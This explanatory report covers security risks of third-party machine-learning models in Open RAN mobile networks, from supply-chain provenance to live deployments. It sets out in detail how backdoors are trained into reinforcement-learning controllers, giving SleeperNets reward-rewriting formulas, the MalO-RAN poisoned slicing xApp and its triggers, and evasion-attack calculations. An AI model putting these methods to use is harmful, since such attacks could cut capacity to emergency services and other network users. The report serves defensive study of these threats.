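# Security risks of third-party machine-learning models in telecom networks: poisoning, backdoors and provenance

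## Where outside models enter a mobile network and what can be wrong with them

Mobile operators use machine-learning models to divide radio capacity among customers, move phones between cells, forecast load and flag faults. Some operators train their own models, and equipment makers ship others with their products. A third-party model is one supplied by someone other than the network operator or the vendor of the equipment it runs on. Somebody may have trained harmful behaviour into such a model before delivery. A model that nobody has tampered with can also give bad results if somebody feeds it false measurements. In either case, the network can act on the output within a fraction of a second, before a person could check it.

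### The path of a call, and where models decide

A phone call or data session crosses two networks, the radio access network (RAN) and the core network. The RAN consists of the base stations and their software. It links the user's device to the core (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026, *ML-Enabled Open RAN*). The core checks the subscriber's identity, keeps track of where the phone is and passes its data on to the internet or to another phone. A voice call on a 5G network travels the same way, as packets that the operator gives priority.

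For decades a handful of vendors controlled the base station, its software and the interfaces between them. In February 2018 AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT DOCOMO and Orange founded the O-RAN ALLIANCE to loosen that control (Broadband Breakfast, *8 Years After Its Founding at Mobile World Congress, Can Open RAN Scale?*, 2026). The alliance's architecture, O-RAN, splits the base station into parts that different companies can supply. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes these parts. The radio unit stands at the cell site and sends and receives the signal. The distributed unit does most of the remaining signal processing and schedules which phone may use which frequency and when. The centralised unit sets up and releases connections and protects user data sent over the air.

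The operator installs control applications on two RAN intelligent controllers (RICs), which sit above the base stations. The near-real-time controller hosts xApps, which act within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The non-real-time controller is part of the operator's management system, the Service Management and Orchestration framework (SMO), and hosts rApps, which work on timescales above 1 second.

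An xApp depends on the E2 interface, which carries telemetry (throughput, error rates, signal strength) from the distributed and centralised units to the near-real-time controller and carries the xApp's instructions back. The traffic is modest. In a laboratory network with ten phones, Groen, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN*, measured an average of 3.5 megabits per second, with an update every 250 milliseconds. The input to a single model can be even smaller. The xApp in *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) uses only 160 numbers, eight measurements at each of the last twenty time steps, and anyone who can alter them can alter its decision.

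Inside the near-real-time controller, xApps also read from and write to a common store, the shared data layer. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) cites the O-RAN requirement that the controller authenticate an xApp before granting it access to this store. Authentication verifies the xApp's identity but does not check the data it then writes, so an xApp from another supplier may treat an altered entry as a real measurement.

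Learned models can also make decisions in other parts of the network. Researchers have proposed dApps, small applications that run on or near the distributed and centralised units and act in under 10 milliseconds; Mayhoub and colleagues class them as an emerging extension. In the core, the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF) trains or runs models and sends their results to other core functions, which may then reroute traffic or treat a device as suspicious. A model can also take over part of the radio link, for example by compressing a phone's report on channel quality, with one half of the model in the phone and the other in the base station. In a non-terrestrial network, whose links pass through satellites or high-altitude platforms, a model can choose which beam serves which area or when a phone should change satellites.

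### One xApp from dataset to update

Suppose a software company sells an xApp that divides each cell's capacity among ordinary phone users, a factory whose machines need low latency, and an ambulance service. Operators call this network slicing, and they call each share a slice. In normal conditions the xApp gives phone users 60 per cent, the factory 25 per cent and the ambulance service 15 per cent, and it revises the split several times a second as telemetry comes in.

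The company first needs data. It may record telemetry in an operator's network, generate data in a simulator or download a public dataset whose contents a stranger chose. It then trains the model, probably by reinforcement learning, which Kirana and colleagues call the preferred method in O-RAN. The training program tries out splits, computes a reward from the resulting service quality, and adjusts the model towards splits that earn higher rewards. The software company controls all of this except what it took from others. Uddin and colleagues say that training a good controller takes more computing than individual operators can sustain, which drives a growing market in ready-trained controllers from vendors and open repositories. The operator can also train the model itself. Mayhoub and colleagues note that models are usually trained in the SMO, which has a view of the whole network, before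 they go to a controller. In that case, an outside company supplies only the application, or a base model that the operator trains further.

Next the vendor packages the trained model with its code and software libraries, usually as a container image, and signs the package with its own cryptographic key. O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) requires this signature, along with a signed bill of materials for every software delivery, and the operator's SMO must validate the signature. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the package since the vendor signed it, but it doesn't show how the model was trained.

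The signed package goes into a catalogue or registry, which either a platform company or the operator may run. *Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for O-RAN RIC Applications* (Chiu, 2026) lists what can go wrong at each stage of an xApp's life. In the build stage, an attacker can take over the build server or slip in a poisoned library. At signing, an attacker can steal the key. In the registry, an attacker can overwrite a version label, so that the operator fetches a different file under a familiar name, or put an old, vulnerable version back into circulation.

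Onboarding is the first step that the operator controls. The operator checks the package, issues the xApp a certificate and decides which telemetry the xApp may read and which instructions it may send. But in the situation Uddin and colleagues describe, the xApp arrives as a frozen proprietary binary that the operator can run but cannot inspect or retrain. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) finds a related gap in earlier security surveys. One of them discusses signature validation for xApps at length but leaves out what a buyer should ask for to verify an opaque model, such as benchmark datasets or training records. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 new or updated O-RAN technical documents released since March 2026* (2026) includes a specification for the onboarding service, though the alliance's security group still counts supply-chain protections among the areas that need further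 specification.

Once the xApp runs, the operator and the controller platform enforce its permissions. When the supplier issues an update, the new file follows the whole path again. Updates matter more here than in older networks because, as Chiu points out, operators used to install large vendor systems on long release cycles and may now install small applications continually from many sources. An operator that carefully examined version 1 still knows little about the weights in version 2.

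Chiu identifies two boundaries where an operator should verify rather than trust: where the package passes from the supplier's systems to the operator's, and where the onboarded application receives its permissions. The analysis rests on reasoning and worked scenarios, not field measurements, but the placement of the boundaries is hard to dispute. Both come after training, so someone else has already fixed how the model behaves by the time the operator has any say.

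### Poisoning, backdoors, evasion and ordinary malicious code

Data poisoning means changing the training data or the training rewards so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. Groen and colleagues give the example of a phone that reports low throughput when its throughput is high; any xApp that learns from such reports will make worse decisions. In the slicing case, somebody who wants more capacity for the factory could have its machines report poor service during the weeks when the software company records its data. The finished model might then give the factory 40 per cent of the capacity when 25 would do. The attacker needs no access to the company's computers and only has to be a customer of the network where the company takes its measurements. This kind of poisoning leaves a constant bias, so an operator who compares the xApp with its predecessor has some chance of noticing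 it.

A backdoor is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. Groen and colleagues describe an xApp for slicing that treats certain users unfairly whenever a particular input arrives. In the running example, the trigger might be a slight, unusual rise and fall in the reported error rate over twenty time steps. When the pattern appears, the model cuts the ambulance service's share of the cell from 15 per cent to zero. Otherwise it divides the cell into shares of 60, 25 and 15 per cent, just as a model without the backdoor would.

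Uddin and colleagues put this into a formal definition. Let s(t) be the true telemetry at time t. The attacker supplies a function f that computes a disturbance from the history of the telemetry, and the model receives

s′(t) = s(t) + f(s(0), …, s(t)).

On all telemetry from normal operation, the backdoored model takes the same actions as the best model without a backdoor, but it takes the harmful action when it receives the altered report s′(t). The network continues from the true state s(t). The ambulances therefore lose real capacity even though the cell was never congested and no error rate rose. A test on recorded normal traffic can miss the backdoor because the two models differ only on inputs that the test does not contain.

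Such an attacker needs access twice, once to plant the behaviour and once to trigger it. One way to plant it is to poison the training data. In the threat model of Uddin and colleagues, the attacker corrupts a fraction of the observations and rewards during training and later injects the trigger into the live telemetry. Other methods demand less of the attacker. *Fox in the Henhouse* examines the practice of training a model alongside ready-made policies from third parties. A malicious policy only has to take part in the training environment, using actions the environment permits. With 3 per cent of the data corrupted, the attack reached a peak success rate above 90 per cent and cut the victim's returns by 80 per cent. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* describes InfrectroRL, which inserts the backdoor after training has finished, and TrojanentRL, which hides it in a component where it survives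 a full retraining of the model. These results concern reinforcement learning in general, so the percentages may not carry over to a radio controller. The attacks do widen the range of possible sources of a backdoor in the supply path, which could include any supplier to the company and anyone who can replace the file before the company signs it.

The second kind of access is often harder to get. To inject a trigger, the attacker needs a way into the live telemetry. An attacker could instead choose a trigger that a few phones can produce by how they behave, and might then need only an ordinary subscription.

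In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a model's inputs while it runs so that it gives a wrong output. The model itself and its training are left untouched. Small changes can be enough. Groen and colleagues describe perturbations that are hard to detect, and they list misled traffic classifiers and wrongly triggered handovers among the possible results. In the case of the slicing xApp, an attacker could lower the reported demand of the ambulance slice a little at a time until the model moves capacity away from it. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (2024) names several ways to reach the inputs: fake base-station units, fake phones, jammers and a malicious xApp on the same controller. The paper concentrates on the malicious xApp because it costs far less than a jammer or a fake base station. It also assumes that this xApp can both read and write the shared data layer.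 If the operator grants read access only, the xApp cannot alter the inputs stored there.

Encryption helps against some of these routes. O-RAN specifies IPsec, a standard protocol for protecting network traffic, on the E2 interface, which stops an outsider with access to the link from inserting false reports. It doesn't protect against a phone that sends false reports or a malicious xApp that the operator has already admitted. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) points out that O-RAN's shared access to system data lets one malicious xApp mislead the others.

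All three attacks can pass checks that might catch malicious code in the application around the model. An xApp is a program, and a hostile supplier can write a few lines that copy telemetry to an outside address, probe neighbouring systems or set the ambulance slice to zero on a certain date. Engineers can read the code if they have it, scanners can check its libraries against lists of known flaws, and access rules can block connections that the application has no reason to open. A model file consists of numbers, and changing them leaves the program code, the list of libraries and the requested permissions the same, so checks that look only at those will not detect the change. However, *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* cites a US government review of Open RAN security which acknowledges that dormant logic and backdoor payloads often escape detection at onboarding. A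 supplier who can ship hostile code unnoticed may not need a backdoored model. Attacking the model is more attractive to someone who expects the code to be inspected or who can reach only the data.

| Fault | What the attacker changes | Access the attacker needs | Result in the slicing xApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data or rewards | Training, possibly only as a customer whose measurements enter the dataset | The factory receives too much capacity all the time |
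| Backdoor | The model's response to a trigger | Training or the delivered file, and later the live inputs | The ambulance slice drops to zero when the trigger appears |
| Evasion attack | Measurements that reach a finished, honest model | Live inputs only | The model reduces the ambulance slice for as long as the false readings last |
| Malicious code | The program around the model | The build system, the registry or the delivered file | The program ignores the model, or copies telemetry out of the network |

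### How far operators use outside models in 2026

Open networks are in commercial use. Rakuten Mobile in Japan serves 10.2 million subscribers through 350,000 cells built from several vendors' parts, Broadband Breakfast reported in March 2026. AT&T is moving from planning to full deployment in the United States, and Deutsche Telekom expects to have 3,000 Open RAN sites in Germany in 2027. These figures give a rough idea of how many networks could use an outside model, but they don't measure how many do.

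The best evidence of actual use concerns rApps. According to TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson’s Agentic rApp as a Service to the test*, AT&T, Vodafone, Telstra and Swisscom are among the early adopters of Ericsson's automation platform, whose library holds rApps from Ericsson, specialist vendors and operators. An Ericsson rApp on Ericsson's own platform is not a third-party model, and some rApps follow fixed rules and contain no learned model. Adoption of the platform therefore shows only that third-party models could enter networks this way. In the same article, James Crawshaw of the research firm Omdia says that many companies claim to offer rApps but "only a small number have demonstrated successful, production-level deployments" with O-RAN-compliant interfaces. He was praising Ericsson's product, but his remark is more believable because it contradicts the industry's general account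 of itself.

The rApp catalogues are growing, and ETN's *Nokia ja Ericsson tiivistävät yhteistyötä autonomisissa verkoissa* reports that Nokia and Ericsson are opening their rApp marketplaces to each other. Under that agreement, an operator with Ericsson's platform can install a Nokia rApp. Any model inside it would strictly be a third-party model, even though it comes from one of the best-known vendors.

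Much of the rest is still being tested. Vivo Brazil, with about 103 million connections, is testing Ericsson's cloud-hosted rApp service. Aira Technologies (2026), a US software company, announced a demonstration with AT&T and Ericsson in which generative AI writes rApps from an operator's stated goals. The release refers to production-ready automation, but the 2025 deployment it describes was in a test environment representing AT&T's network. Blackman (2026), in *AI-RAN leaves the lab; 5G apps don’t, yet (Telco Diary)*, describes live-network trials of AI-RAN, which combines AI and radio processing, and thinks commercial breakthroughs in telecom infrastructure are some way off.

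Marketing should be read separately from both. RCR Wireless News' *VodafoneThree puts P.I. Works’ SMO at the center of network transformation* (2026) is a sponsored article that the supplier co-wrote. The market researcher SNS Telecom & Research projects in RCR Wireless News' *SMO/RIC-based RAN automation gains momentum (Reader Forum)* (2026) that spending on SMO and controller platforms and their applications will grow 40 per cent a year through 2030. The projection does not separate spending on outside models from the rest of the total, and a high growth rate is easy to reach from a small base.

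These reports show only that operators run platforms that accept outside rApps and that a few suppliers have production deployments. None identifies an outside company's trained model in an xApp that controls a commercial network in near real time, and none counts outside models of any kind. The growing market that Uddin and colleagues describe may be coming, but these reports show little of it. Outside software is closest to ordinary use in rApps, which run on the non-real-time controller. Riggio (2026) observes, however, that security studies have concentrated on the near-real-time controller and its xApps and have given little scrutiny to third-party rApps, even though the non-real-time controller hosts models, gathers data and originates the policies that the faster controller follows.

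### The record of incidents

No confirmed case of a poisoned or backdoored model in a live telecom network appears in the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security updates, the research papers or the trade reports discussed above. Researchers have planted backdoors in xApps on an emulated network, which shows that the attack is feasible but not how often it happens. During 2024, the O-RAN ALLIANCE added 39 threats to AI and machine learning to its threat analysis (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2025). It drew on general lists of machine-learning risks from OWASP, a software-security foundation, and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and named no attack on an operator's model. The same update reports an increase in successful attacks on telecom companies by insiders working for nation states. None of these attacks is said to have involved a model, but the trend is relevant to the supply path because an insider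 with access to the onboarding system could swap a model file or widen an application's permissions.

The simplest explanation for the lack of recorded incidents is that few outside models are in live use, and attackers have had easier ways in. But an attack could also have gone unnoticed, because a backdoor of the kind Uddin and colleagues define would be hard to recognise. The ambulance service would lose capacity for a few seconds, the telemetry from those seconds would show bad radio conditions, and an engineer would have good reason to believe it. There is also no obvious place to report such a finding. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's disclosure programme covers its specifications and the prototype software of its open-source community, but not a commercial supplier's trained model.

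## Training a backdoor into a radio controller

Researchers have no attack on a live network to study, so they have learned about backdoored controllers from experiments, many of them on video games and simulated vehicles. In *How to Poison an xApp*, Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025) trained two attacks from that work into an xApp that divides radio capacity among slices. One of the attacks worked about nine times out of ten under some settings and almost never under others, depending on what the attacker changed during training.

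### What the attacker wants from the model

The first case is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as an xApp that labels traffic as video, voice or web browsing. The attacker wants the model to label an ordinary input x correctly, but to give a label of the attacker's choice to δ(x), the same input with the trigger added. Attackers usually do this by adding the trigger to a small share of the training examples and changing their labels. The model learns its ordinary task from the untouched examples and the response to the trigger from the altered ones.

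A slicing controller trained by reinforcement learning has no labels for an attacker to change. The state is the latest telemetry, the action is a division of the cell's capacity, and the policy is the rule, encoded in a neural network's weights, that chooses an action for each state. The reward is a score for service quality, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over the long run. Later rewards count for less, because a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the expected total of discounted rewards from that state onward under the policy.

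The attacker therefore alters the states and the rewards that the training program sees, until the harmful action looks like the best one whenever the trigger is present. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, write the objective in two parts:

attack success: maximise the average of π⁺(δ(s), a⁺) over states s

attack stealth: minimise the average of |V⁺(s) − V(s)| over states s

Here a⁺ is the target action, which in the slicing example is the split that leaves the ambulance service with nothing. π⁺(δ(s), a⁺) is the probability that the poisoned policy chooses a⁺ when the trigger is present. V⁺(s) and V(s) are the values of the poisoned policy and a clean policy from state s without the trigger.

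*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) also requires that a clean policy perform about as well with the trigger as without it. Without that condition, an ordinary evasion attack could be mistaken for a backdoor.

### Fixed rewards in TrojDRL

Kiourti and colleagues trained agents to play six Atari games, with a patch of three by three pixels in the corner of the screen as the trigger. At regular intervals during training, their code stamped the patch onto the screen that the agent received and replaced the reward for that step:

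r = +1 if the agent took the target action, −1 if it took any other

Both numbers matter because, if every action earned a high reward when the patch was present, the training program would assign a high value to any screen with the patch but would not favor any one action.

The experiments covered two kinds of attacker. The strong attacker is a company the victim has hired to do the training, and it can overwrite the agent's actions as well as the states and rewards. It forces the target action in half of the poisoned steps and a different action in the other half, so that training includes enough of both. The weak attacker controls only the training environment and has to wait for the agent to try the target action on its own.

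A targeted attack needed 20,000 poisoned states out of 80 million, or 0.025 per cent. When the patch was present, the poisoned agents took the target action 99 to 100 per cent of the time. In the game Breakout, a clean agent facing the patch lasted an average of 723 consecutive states before losing a life. An agent poisoned by the strong attacker lasted 24 and one poisoned by the weak attacker lasted 26, so the strong attacker gained almost nothing by forcing the agent's actions. Without the patch, the poisoned agents survived about as long as the clean one.

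Atari games are easy targets, though, and a fixed reward can fail where an action has lasting consequences. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) gives a small example in which an agent chooses once between two actions. The good action earns a reward of 1 at every later step, forever, while the target action ends the episode with no reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the good action is worth 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 99.

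Under the TrojDRL rewards, the target action in this choice earns +1 and nothing afterwards, for a total of 1. The good action earns −1 at once and 99 later, for a total of 98. Training will therefore favour the good action even when the trigger is present, and the attack fails. To make the target action score higher, the attacker would need a fixed reward above 49.5, while the task's own rewards never exceed 1. An attacker targeting a slicing controller faces a milder version of this problem, because data that the controller fails to send now waits in a queue and can lower the rewards of the following steps.

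A fixed reward can also make the backdoor easier to detect. In another example, *SleeperNets* (Rathbun et al.) describes an agent that can reach its goal by a fast or a slow path. The slow path passes through more states in which the attacker may add the reward, so the agent learns to take it even when the trigger is absent. An operator might notice such a controller because it performs badly.

### Rewards adjusted after the episode in SleeperNets

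SleeperNets changes when the attacker intervenes. The attack code lets the agent finish an episode, then edits the record before the training program learns from it. By then the code has the rewards that followed each action, so it can calculate how much it must change them to teach the agent the backdoor.

The code first picks a random share of the recorded steps. That share, β, is the poisoning budget. At each chosen step t it adds the trigger to the recorded state. It also estimates the value V̂ of the states at t and t + 1 by adding up the discounted rewards that actually followed. Then it rewrites two rewards:

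r(t) ← ±c − αγV̂(t + 1)

r(t − 1) ← r(t − 1) − γr(t) + γV̂(t)

The constant c is added if the agent took the target action and subtracted otherwise. The term with V̂(t + 1) subtracts the expected future reward, scaled by α, from the present reward, so that only the choice of action matters. The second line corrects the reward for the previous step. Without this correction, the altered reward would carry back to earlier steps and teach the agent to seek or avoid states where the trigger tends to appear.

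In the two-action example, with c = 1 and α = 1, the good action now earns −1 − 99 = −100 at once and 99 later, a total of −1. The target action still earns +1, which is higher, and it would remain higher however large the good action's later reward was.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the altered task always takes the target action when the trigger is present and is also optimal for the original task. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the true values. It applies to an optimal policy, which real training only approaches, but the experimental results were still close to the theory. In six environments, including simulated driving, robot navigation and bitcoin trading, SleeperNets reached 100 per cent attack success, and the poisoned agents earned at least 96.5 per cent of a clean agent's return. Attack success for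 TrojDRL, an older attack, ranged from 57 to almost 100 per cent. The comparison used a version of TrojDRL that could not overwrite actions, which gave both attackers equal access but left out TrojDRL's strongest form.

This method produces conspicuous rewards. In Rathbun and colleagues' experiments with the game Q*bert, normal rewards ran from 0 to 1, but altered rewards went as high as 6 and as low as −5. Clipping rewards to their natural range during training undoes much of the attack, and flagging every reward outside that range would expose it. These precautions help an honest supplier whose training server has an intruder, but not an operator whose supplier is the attacker, since nobody outside the supplier sees the rewards.

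*BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2023) also reduces the traces of an attack. It poisons only the states in which a wrong action does the most damage and computes a separate trigger for each, which cut the poisoned share to 0.003 per cent of training steps. The attacker needs a simulator of the task to find those states.

In *Adversarial Inception*, Rathbun and colleagues propose Q-Incept, an attack that keeps every reward within its natural range and changes the recorded actions so that a good result seems to have come from the target action. With rewards restricted to that range, Q-Incept reached 100 per cent success in five of seven environments, while SleeperNets and TrojDRL often failed.

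To test their input filter, ORAN-DEFEND, Uddin and colleagues have since adapted all four attacks to an xApp with only two actions, maintaining service or degrading it.

### MalO-RAN: a poisoned slicing xApp

Lacava and colleagues built a framework called MalO-RAN to bring TrojDRL and SleeperNets to mobile networks. Their attacker is a supplier who trains the xApp, has full access to the model and offers the result in a catalogue. They left the weaker attacker, who controls only the data or environment, for later work because O-RAN requires models to complete their main training offline, before they control a network.

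This choice limits what the results can show about poisoned public datasets. SleeperNets has to edit the record after every episode, so the attacker must be inside the training process. Someone who only publishes bad telemetry in the hope that a supplier will use it cannot do that. MalO-RAN's results are therefore evidence about a dishonest supplier or an intruder on an honest supplier's training server.

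The training data came from a public dataset recorded on Colosseum, a large emulator where researchers run cellular software over real radios while programmable chips imitate the effects of distance and obstacles on the signal. The dataset covers 73 hours of operation with seven base stations and 42 user devices, with measurements every 250 milliseconds. After cleaning, it contained about 35.5 million observations. Each base station divided its 50 resource blocks, the units in which it allocates radio capacity, among three slices. The broadband slice carried 4 megabits per second for each user, while the slices for machines and for low-latency traffic carried only tens of kilobits.

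The controller was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. It chose among 21 allocations, which gave a slice between 3 and 42 blocks. For each slice, the reward compared the number of blocks users received with the number they had requested. Lacava and colleagues wanted to see how each altered measurement affected the decision, so they removed a component that earlier xApps on this dataset had used to compress the telemetry. The attacker wanted the controller to give the broadband slice its minimum of 3 blocks. A company could use such an attack to give a competitor's customers a bad connection.

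Lacava and colleagues built two triggers. The first uses values within the valid range of the measurements, with 19 connected devices (the dataset runs from 1 to 20) and a power headroom of 15 (the dataset runs from 0 to 31). Power headroom is the transmission power a phone still has in reserve. The second trigger uses impossible values: −1 for the amount of data waiting in the downlink queue, −2 for the downlink throughput and −3 for the number of packets sent. The researchers expected a defender to spot the negative numbers at once and the first trigger's values to pass as normal.

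They then trained the controller with four poisoning budgets. The success rates below are averages over several sizes of reward change.

| Observations poisoned | TrojDRL, trigger in valid range | TrojDRL, trigger outside range | SleeperNets, trigger in valid range | SleeperNets, trigger outside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.56% | 0.64% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 0.45% | 0.32% | 90.4% | 91.2% |
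| 10% | 0.43% | 0.41% | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| 25% | 0.37% | 0.26% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

A controller that picked among the 21 allocations at random would choose the target 4.8 per cent of the time. Every TrojDRL figure is below that, as are the SleeperNets figures at 0.5 and 25 per cent. In those runs, the model learned no useful link between the trigger and the target, and it mostly avoided a bad allocation.

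Lacava and colleagues attribute the failure of TrojDRL to its fixed rewards, which cannot adapt to different states. That agrees with the theory, but their test also put TrojDRL at a disadvantage. Lacava and colleagues changed the reward by a fixed offset of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5, whereas Kiourti and colleagues had replaced it with the largest or smallest reward that their normalised scale allowed. SleeperNets started from the same offsets, but its correction for future rewards can make the total change much larger. A supplier with no reason to hide the rewards could try a larger offset, but the table has no results for TrojDRL in that case.

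The attack also needed a higher poisoning rate than in the games. Rathbun and colleagues had reported rates below 0.05 per cent, but 0.5 per cent was too little for the radio controller. Lacava and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the task, which has 21 actions and many measurements, and conclude that a stealthy attack on an xApp takes considerable effort. But for a supplier who already trains the model, poisoning 1 per cent of the observations takes hardly more effort than poisoning 0.05 per cent.

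### What the choice of trigger shows

The plausible trigger worked as well as the impossible one. Lacava and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge of mobile networks does little to raise an attacker's success rate. That knowledge could still make the trigger much harder to detect, because a filter that rejects negative throughput will not stop an attacker who picks believable values.

The plausible trigger values, however, are within the dataset's range but, like a negative throughput, never occur in it. The dataset has observations with more and fewer than 19 connected devices but none with exactly 19, and its power headroom is always either 0 or 31. This absence is the condition under which the SleeperNets proof holds, and it may explain why the two triggers performed alike.

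A commercial cell might well have 19 connected devices, and phones can report headrooms between the two extremes. If a supplier trained on richer data, it would include clean observations with the same values as the poisoned ones. The backdoor might then be harder to train, or it might fire by accident and draw attention. Rathbun and colleagues say their attack can tolerate some natural occurrences of the trigger if they are rare enough, but nobody has yet shown how rare they must be for the slicing xApp. A buyer who replayed all 73 hours as an acceptance test would miss the backdoor, because the gaps in the data mean the trigger never appears.

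Lacava and colleagues chose their triggers by hand, using simple statistics. *SleeperNets* did not optimise its triggers either. *TooBadRL* (2025) describes a method that searches for the best moment to inject a trigger, the best inputs to alter and the best values to give them. With one common training algorithm, it reached success rates of 97 to 99.9 per cent on four simulated control tasks. None was a radio task, but the result gives some reason to think that a backdoor in an xApp could exceed a 91 per cent success rate.

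### The failure at 25 per cent

The collapse at 25 per cent is surprising, since one would expect more poison to strengthen the backdoor. Lacava and colleagues say the exact cause is hard to determine and offer two possible explanations.

The first explanation is that, with a quarter of the observations altered, the poisoned measurements may no longer have matched the rewards in any consistent way, so the controller learned to ignore them. This is possible, but in SleeperNets the trigger and the bonus always appear together, so more examples should make the link easier to learn.

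The second possible explanation is that the altered rewards outweighed the real ones early in training, so that the model always chose the target allocation, with or without the trigger. The attack code stops poisoning once this happens, and the run then ends with fewer attacks than planned. Such a model would be useless to an operator and would fail any trial. It would also score close to 100 per cent on the usual measure, which applies the trigger and counts how often the model chooses the target allocation, but the table shows about 1 per cent. The explanation can be right only if something else also happened, for instance if the model later stopped always choosing the target allocation and lost its response to the trigger in the process.

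Similar drops have appeared outside mobile networks. Rathbun and colleagues forced all attacks to keep rewards in their natural range. As the budget rose from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, the success of SleeperNets fell from 46 per cent to zero in the game Frogger and from 43 to 11 per cent in Pacman. TrojDRL showed the same pattern in both games. The clipped rewards set these experiments apart from MalO-RAN, so the cause may be different, but the results make it less likely that the drop is peculiar to the radio data.

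Lacava and colleagues did not test budgets between 0.5 and 1 per cent or between 10 and 25 per cent, so the exact limits of the working range are unknown. This matters less to a supplier, who can train the model several times, measure the success rate after each run and ship the version that works. An intruder on somebody else's training server may get only one attempt and may not see the finished model before it goes on sale, so setting the budget too high is a real risk.

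A supplier also has easier methods than altering rewards. In BackdooRL, an earlier attack that Rathbun and colleagues mention, the attacker controls the whole training procedure and teaches the agent the harmful behaviour by imitation. SleeperNets changes only the data that flow through the training algorithm. A supplier willing to write a dishonest training program is not limited in this way, so the 91 per cent in MalO-RAN probably understates what that supplier could do.

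### The live test

A success rate on recorded data measures only how often the model picks the wrong allocation. To see what happens to the people on the network, Lacava and colleagues packaged one of the poisoned models as an xApp, installed it on an O-RAN-compliant near-real-time controller and let it run a software base station on Colosseum. They chose a SleeperNets model with a budget of 10 per cent and the trigger in the valid range.

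One user device on the broadband slice downloaded data as fast as the connection allowed. For about 21 seconds the xApp followed the demand and gave the slice around 30 of the 50 resource blocks. When the trigger began, the allocation fell to 3 blocks and the device's throughput dropped by 87 per cent on average, roughly in proportion to the lost capacity. About one triggered input in eleven did not produce the target action, so the allocation occasionally jumped back up briefly, but too rarely to give the user a usable connection.

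The queue of data waiting for the device also shrank by half on average. The download used TCP, an internet protocol that slows the sender when the path is congested, so less data reached the base station. An operator therefore could not have relied on growing queues to detect the problem.

The paper reports an average network performance degradation of 87 per cent, which refers to the throughput of one device in one slice. The machine and low-latency slices had no users in the test, so the attack's effect on them could not be measured. If the slice had contained several devices, the base station would have had to share the 3 blocks among them, and some users might have lost their connection entirely while others were less affected.

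The test also used the same base station software and emulator that had produced the training data. A commercial network has other equipment and busier cells, so its telemetry will look different. That could weaken the backdoor or the model's normal behaviour, and if the model performed poorly from the first day, the operator would remove it before an attack could take place. The evidence for normal behaviour is weaker than the evidence for attack success. The returns recorded during training include the rewards that the attacker altered, so they are a poor measure of the model's normal performance. The model appeared to behave normally in the 21 seconds before the attack, but that is a short trial.

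Alina Oprea co-wrote both *SleeperNets* and the MalO-RAN paper, and *SleeperNets*' first author supplied resources for the later work. Such overlap is normal when a method is carried into a new field, but it means that the 90 per cent figure is not an independent confirmation. The group has announced that its code is open. Other researchers would need to train the backdoor on different data to show how easily it transfers.

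The largest advantage the experimenters gave the attacker was control over the trigger. They could feed the trigger values to the xApp whenever they liked, whereas a real attacker would first need access to the live telemetry. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) makes the same objection to backdoor research on robots, because an attacker can often manipulate only part of what a robot observes. Its test on a small wheeled robot used printed patterns, which change the camera image but not the robot's other readings.

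The MalO-RAN trigger has this difficulty. A phone reports its own power headroom and could lie about it, but the base station counts the connected devices. In the live test, one device was connected and the trigger required 19, so an attacker would have had to bring 18 more devices into the cell to trigger the backdoor without altering the telemetry.

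## Misleading an honest model with false measurements

In the MalO-RAN test, the backdoor did nothing until the experimenters put the trigger values into the live telemetry. An attacker who can alter live telemetry may not need a backdoor. Any trained model has some inputs close to the point where its decision changes, and slightly altering one of these inputs can turn a right answer into a wrong one, even if the supplier was honest.

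### The smallest change that alters the output

Let x be the measurements that reach the model, f(x) its decision, and δ the change that the attacker adds. An evasion attack looks for

the smallest ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. An attacker who wants one particular wrong decision y needs f(x + δ) = y instead. Experimenters usually turn the problem round: they fix a limit ε on the size of the change and count how often an attack within that limit succeeds.

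Suppose a linear classifier decides whether the ambulance slice needs more capacity. It reads the amount of data waiting, q, and the error rate, e, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and computes

score = 3q + 4e − 4

The model grants more capacity if the score, 3q + 4e − 4, is above zero. The cell reports q = 0.6 and e = 0.7, so the score is 1.8 + 2.8 − 4 = 0.6 and the ambulances get their capacity. The shortest distance from these values to the point where the decision changes is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, 0.6 / √(3² + 4²) = 0.12. The attacker covers that distance by lowering q by 0.072 and e by 0.096, which brings the score to exactly zero, so the ambulances get no extra capacity.

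To keep the largest single change as small as possible, the attacker would lower both measurements by 0.6 / (3 + 4), or about 0.086. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard attack, applies the same approach to a neural network. It calculates whether raising or lowering each input pushes the output toward an error, then moves every input by ε in that direction.

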